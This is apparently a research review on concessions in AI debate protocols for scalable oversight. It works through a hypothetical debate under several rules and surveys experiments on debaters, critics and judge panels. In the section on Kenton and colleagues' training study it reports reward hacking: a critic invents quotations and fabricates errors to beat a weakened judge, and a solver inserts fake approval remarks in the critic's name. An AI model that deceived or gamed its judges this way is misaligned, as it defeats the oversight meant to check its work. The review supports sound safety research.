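An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The dishonest debater claims that a change to a program will work on a company's live system. They give two subclaims, and both must be true:

1. The live system runs version 2 of a certain library.
2. The change works with version 2.

In round 1, the honest debater accepts the first subclaim by mistake and disputes the second. In round 2, the dishonest debater says that the change affects two functions, one for dates and one for currencies, and that both work with version 2. The honest debater disputes only the date function. In round 3, the dishonest debater quotes a test report that shows the date function works. According to the same report, the testers had to use a separate machine because the live system still runs version 1. The change fails with version 1, so the original claim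 is false.

| Rule | What happens after round 3 | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The last round decides | The judge rules only on the date function, which works | Dishonest debater |
| Return with a penalty | The debaters return to the original question, and the honest debater cites the report | Honest debater on the original question; the total score depends on the penalty |
| Good-faith backtracking | Nobody goes back, because the report is not an answer to a cross-examination question | Dishonest debater |
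| Recursion payments | The honest debater pays to debate the version, if the rules allow them to choose a conceded subclaim | Honest debater if they may choose it; otherwise dishonest debater |
| Hamblin's dialogue rules | The honest debater withdraws the concession or demands that the opponent resolve the contradiction | Honest debater |
| Rule 36(b) | The honest debater asks the judge for permission to withdraw the concession | Honest debater if the judge agrees; otherwise dishonest debater |

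If the debaters return to the original question, the dishonest debater keeps the points they earned for being right about the date function. The penalty for their false claim about the live system must outweigh those points. Otherwise, they could come out ahead by defending a false claim with a true subclaim.

Backtracking would give a different result if the honest debater had discovered the problem by asking the opponent which version the live system runs. If the opponent unexpectedly answered "version 1", both debaters would return to round 1. The opponent would have to stand by that answer, and the honest debater could dispute the first subclaim.

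Under Hamblin's rules, the honest debater may not need to withdraw the concession. If quoting the report counts as accepting what it says, the dishonest debater is committed to both versions and has to give one up. If they give up version 2, the original argument fails, and if they give up the report, they have no evidence for the date function.

Under Rule 36(b), the request to withdraw the concession has a good chance of succeeding. The original question depends on the version, so withdrawal would help the judge decide it. The dishonest debater has spent two rounds relying on the concession, but the judge can restore those two rounds of depth.

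Now suppose that the test report is two years old, and the company has since installed version 2. The concession was correct, and ending the debate after round 3 gives the right verdict without further work. The honest debater may not know this when deciding whether to reopen the question. With a penalty of two points out of 100 for reopening, a debater who would otherwise certainly lose should reopen if they see more than a 2% chance of winning that way. A dishonest debater in the same position would do the same, so a penalty this small would stop very few hopeless attempts. The rules could also require new evidence, such as a quotation from a document that neither debater had cited before the concession. A debater could meet that requirement with the test report, but not just by changing their mind.

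## What experiments show about concessions

Concessions help a judge only if most of the subclaims that debaters concede are true, most of those they challenge are false, and the judge decides better or faster by setting the conceded points aside. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these conditions directly in a recursive debate. The evidence comes from simpler debates and from non-competitive discussions between models.

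### Physics debates at OpenAI

The OpenAI debates of 2019 and 2020 came closest to testing concessions, because their rules let debaters concede formally. Michael and colleagues report that most of the physics problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The OpenAI researchers wanted rules that would let a judge choose the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

Structured rounds stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions, and cross-examination helped when words changed meaning, but the researchers found no solution to obfuscated arguments.

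Judges also often needed the 99% confidence mentioned earlier, because small doubts add up over a long argument. An argument that depends on 30 independent statements has a 74% chance of being right if each statement is 99% likely to be true, and a 29% chance if each is 96% likely.

Because the researchers kept changing the rules, their debates are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

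### Claims that nobody refutes

In the New York University experiments on science fiction stories, Michael and colleagues compared debate between two opposing experts with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

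The single experts quoted more new text from the story, about 402 characters per round compared with 362 for the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't, so debaters need less direct evidence. This is the best available sign that judges benefit from giving unchallenged claims more credence. But the judges also heard refutations and saw quotations from the other side, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

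Silence is weaker evidence that a claim is true when debaters rarely respond to each other, because false claims also go unchallenged. Michael and colleagues also ran debates with GPT-4 on both sides, and judges rated how well the debaters responded to opposing arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. With GPT-4, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy: judge accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy.

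These debates had no formal concessions, and the researchers' list of errors has no category for mistaken concessions. In 38% of the debates judges got wrong, the researchers found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Setting agreed points aside might help such judges by giving them less to read, but nobody tested this.

### Debaters who may not concede

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) banned concessions in a larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The instructions to each copy included the sentence "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement."

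The experiments involved 507 human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the correct statement before and after a session. The models in the table judged without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Format | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
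| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people even though neither side could concede its statement, so the improvement did not depend on that kind of concession. The results can't show whether a debater defending a false statement would have conceded it after a good refutation, or how judges would have interpreted the concession.

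The ban covered more than the assigned statement. Each debater also had to argue from a general belief and could never assume its opposite. In a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the debater on the false side had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed. Admitting that one had flown might have settled the dispute in a sentence, but the judge instead had to read up to 600 words of argument. Carro and colleagues required this because they thought that models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards the same position.

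Confident judges were still often wrong. When people who had read a debate were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, and only 28% of judgments were that confident. In the experiment with science fiction stories, Michael and colleagues found that human judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right 88% of the time. Both groups decided whole questions, which is harder than deciding the small statements at the end of a recursive debate, but they were still much less reliable than the physics arguments required.

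### Training a critic not to concede

AI critics may concede often at first, then lose the habit when training rewards them for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model using another AI's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

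In each debate, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob, played by the same model, criticises her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If she gets six of the eight votes, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25.

The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that changed the answer. An alternative prompt told him never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if he couldn't find an error, to point the judge to the part most worth checking. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and both prompts led to the same behaviour.

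The scoring explains why. Bob has no answer of his own to defend, so he gives up the whole debate if he confirms Alice's answer. The judge will then probably vote for her and Bob will score almost nothing, whereas even a weak criticism might win him one vote in eight. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, by contrast, a debater could concede a minor objection and still win.

When Alice's accuracy peaked, about 75% of her answers were correct, so an honest critic who could always recognize a correct answer would have conceded about three in four debates. The trained Bob instead challenged nearly everything, true or false, so the judge could learn very little from his challenges. A concession from him might have been good evidence, because he gave up so much by conceding, but he hardly ever made one.

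Lack of ability probably doesn't explain this. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do it reasonably well. He learned much more slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Some of Bob's criticisms were useful, such as those pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claim that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts accurate for longer.

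Training also discouraged harmful concessions. In one test, the prompt told Bob to mislead the judge, which meant defending Alice's solution if it was wrong. At first he often missed or accepted obvious errors in her mathematics. Later, with the weakened judge, he fabricated errors instead, because the reward had trained him to attack her solution whether or not it was right.

Debate still improved Alice's answers. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob as critic, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. Without a critic, her accuracy later fell as she learned to fool the judge, but with Bob it held up. None of this improvement came from setting agreed points aside, because the judge always considered the whole solution.

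Rewarding agreement might not be a simple fix. Kenton and colleagues mention that early experiments allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. They also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit sometimes left him too little space to explain a subtle error.

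### A concession that nobody made

A model can also learn to fake its opponent's concession. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, Alice began to include fake remarks from the judge or Bob in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

One problem is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that the eighth of the day's nine letters has already been typed. The correct answer is 704. Alice answers 128 because she overlooks that the ninth letter may already have been typed, or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. Her solution includes comments in Bob's name approving each step, and adds that "Bob can't find flaws." The judge accepted her answer despite instructions stating that Bob did not take part. The judge also repeated her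 faulty reasoning, so the fake approval may not have been the reason.

Alice no longer did this late in training when she faced a real critic. A recursive debate could prevent it by recording concessions separately from the arguments, so that no debater can write one for the other.

### What models mean when they agree

Cooperative discussions produce far more agreement, but how much depends heavily on the instructions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some instructions were to seek common ground and concede good points, while others were to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. With each reply, a model rated how much it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own answer to the survey question for the researcher.

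Models strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instructions, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under the hostile ones and 65% to 92% with no instruction about tone. They strongly disagreed in only 9 of 7,797 replies. A judge who sees two models agree therefore needs to know what their developers told them to do.

Agreement also rarely meant that a model had changed its answer. In discussions between two models, the models changed their answers in only about 4% to 5% of turns. The table shows how often they did so after the other model mildly disagreed.

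| Response to the other model's disagreement | Two copies of one model | Two models from one family | Two models from different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees with it | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Mildly agrees with it | Too few cases | 54% | 18% |
| Mildly disagrees with it | 2% | 3% | 2% |

In the top row, which covers only 16 to 20 turns for each kind of pair, models that fully accepted a criticism usually changed their answers, while models that partly accepted one often kept theirs. This suggests that full and partial acceptance should count differently. Recursive debate would need debaters to say explicitly "I accept this subclaim", because the judge can't safely treat partial agreement as a stipulation.

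Keeping an answer after accepting a criticism can be reasonable. In one discussion, two models rejected the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. One objected to two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both objections, revised its reasoning and kept its conclusion. The 2019 rules were meant to allow this kind of correction.

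Qian also secretly instructed one model to oppose the other. The other model then disagreed much more often, but changed its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% without the instruction. Because these questions have no correct answers, the study can't show whether models concede true points more readily than false ones.

### Giving way to a majority

In the group discussions described earlier, models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer was known. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI judges who discussed a debate before giving their final verdicts. They gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic and formed panels of three or seven judges. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed models from several companies. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed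 their answers.

| Panel | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of the same model, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in an analysis of three-judge panels that accounted for confidence. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. Their judges also had different demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not be the only reason.

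Requiring a unanimous verdict made conformity worse. In panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25.1% when it didn't. Accuracy in the panels that had to agree fell from 49% to 44% during discussion.

Discussion did not make people more accurate either. In the discussion groups, 63% of people were right after reading a debate and 62% after talking it over. When the researchers instead combined separate judgments, weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. If several judges decide the last dispute in a recursive debate, they should therefore probably vote without conferring.

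The behaviour of these judges, who had nothing to gain by disagreeing, is not a reliable guide to how often debaters in a recursive debate would accept false subclaims. Neither is that of the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues, which had nothing to gain by agreeing. The debaters' incentives fall somewhere in between, since they may sometimes help their own case by conceding a subclaim.

### How to test stipulated subclaims

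Prover-estimator debate also appears to have no published trial with real models, and Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical proposals. In that protocol, Bob states probabilities instead of conceding, so a trial would mainly test how accurate those probabilities are.

A direct test of stipulated subclaims would need problems where researchers know whether every subclaim is true. Long computer programs would work, because researchers can run them and check the result of each step. They could assign one debater the wrong answer, let both debaters concede or challenge subclaims, and train both to win.

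Researchers could privately ask a separate copy of the debater, which gets no reward for winning, whether each subclaim is true. Comparing its answers with the debater's public responses would help distinguish mistaken responses from strategic ones.

| Subclaim | Private belief | If the debater concedes | If the debater challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct concession | Strategic challenge |
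| True | False | Concession that happens to be right | Honest mistake |
| False | False | Strategic concession | Correct challenge |
| False | True | Honest mistake | Challenge that happens to be right |

If debaters challenged 90% of false subclaims, about 400 independent false subclaims would be enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points.

To measure the effect on verdicts, researchers could show the same debates to three groups of judges, all with the same time limit:

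- Judges who treat conceded subclaims as settled.
- Judges who see the same arguments but don't know what the debaters conceded, and may reject any subclaim.
- Judges who treat conceded subclaims as settled, except for false ones, which the researchers point out.

Stipulations help if the judges who accept every concession do better than those who don't know about the concessions. If the accepting judges do worse than the judges who receive warnings, the gap shows how much harm false stipulations cause. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% would take about 900 debates per group by the usual statistical standards, or fewer if the analysis accounts for every group seeing the same debates.

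Researchers should repeat these measurements throughout training. Debaters could make frequent and mostly honest concessions before training, then learn to stop making them as training proceeds. A test that used only untrained models would miss this change.
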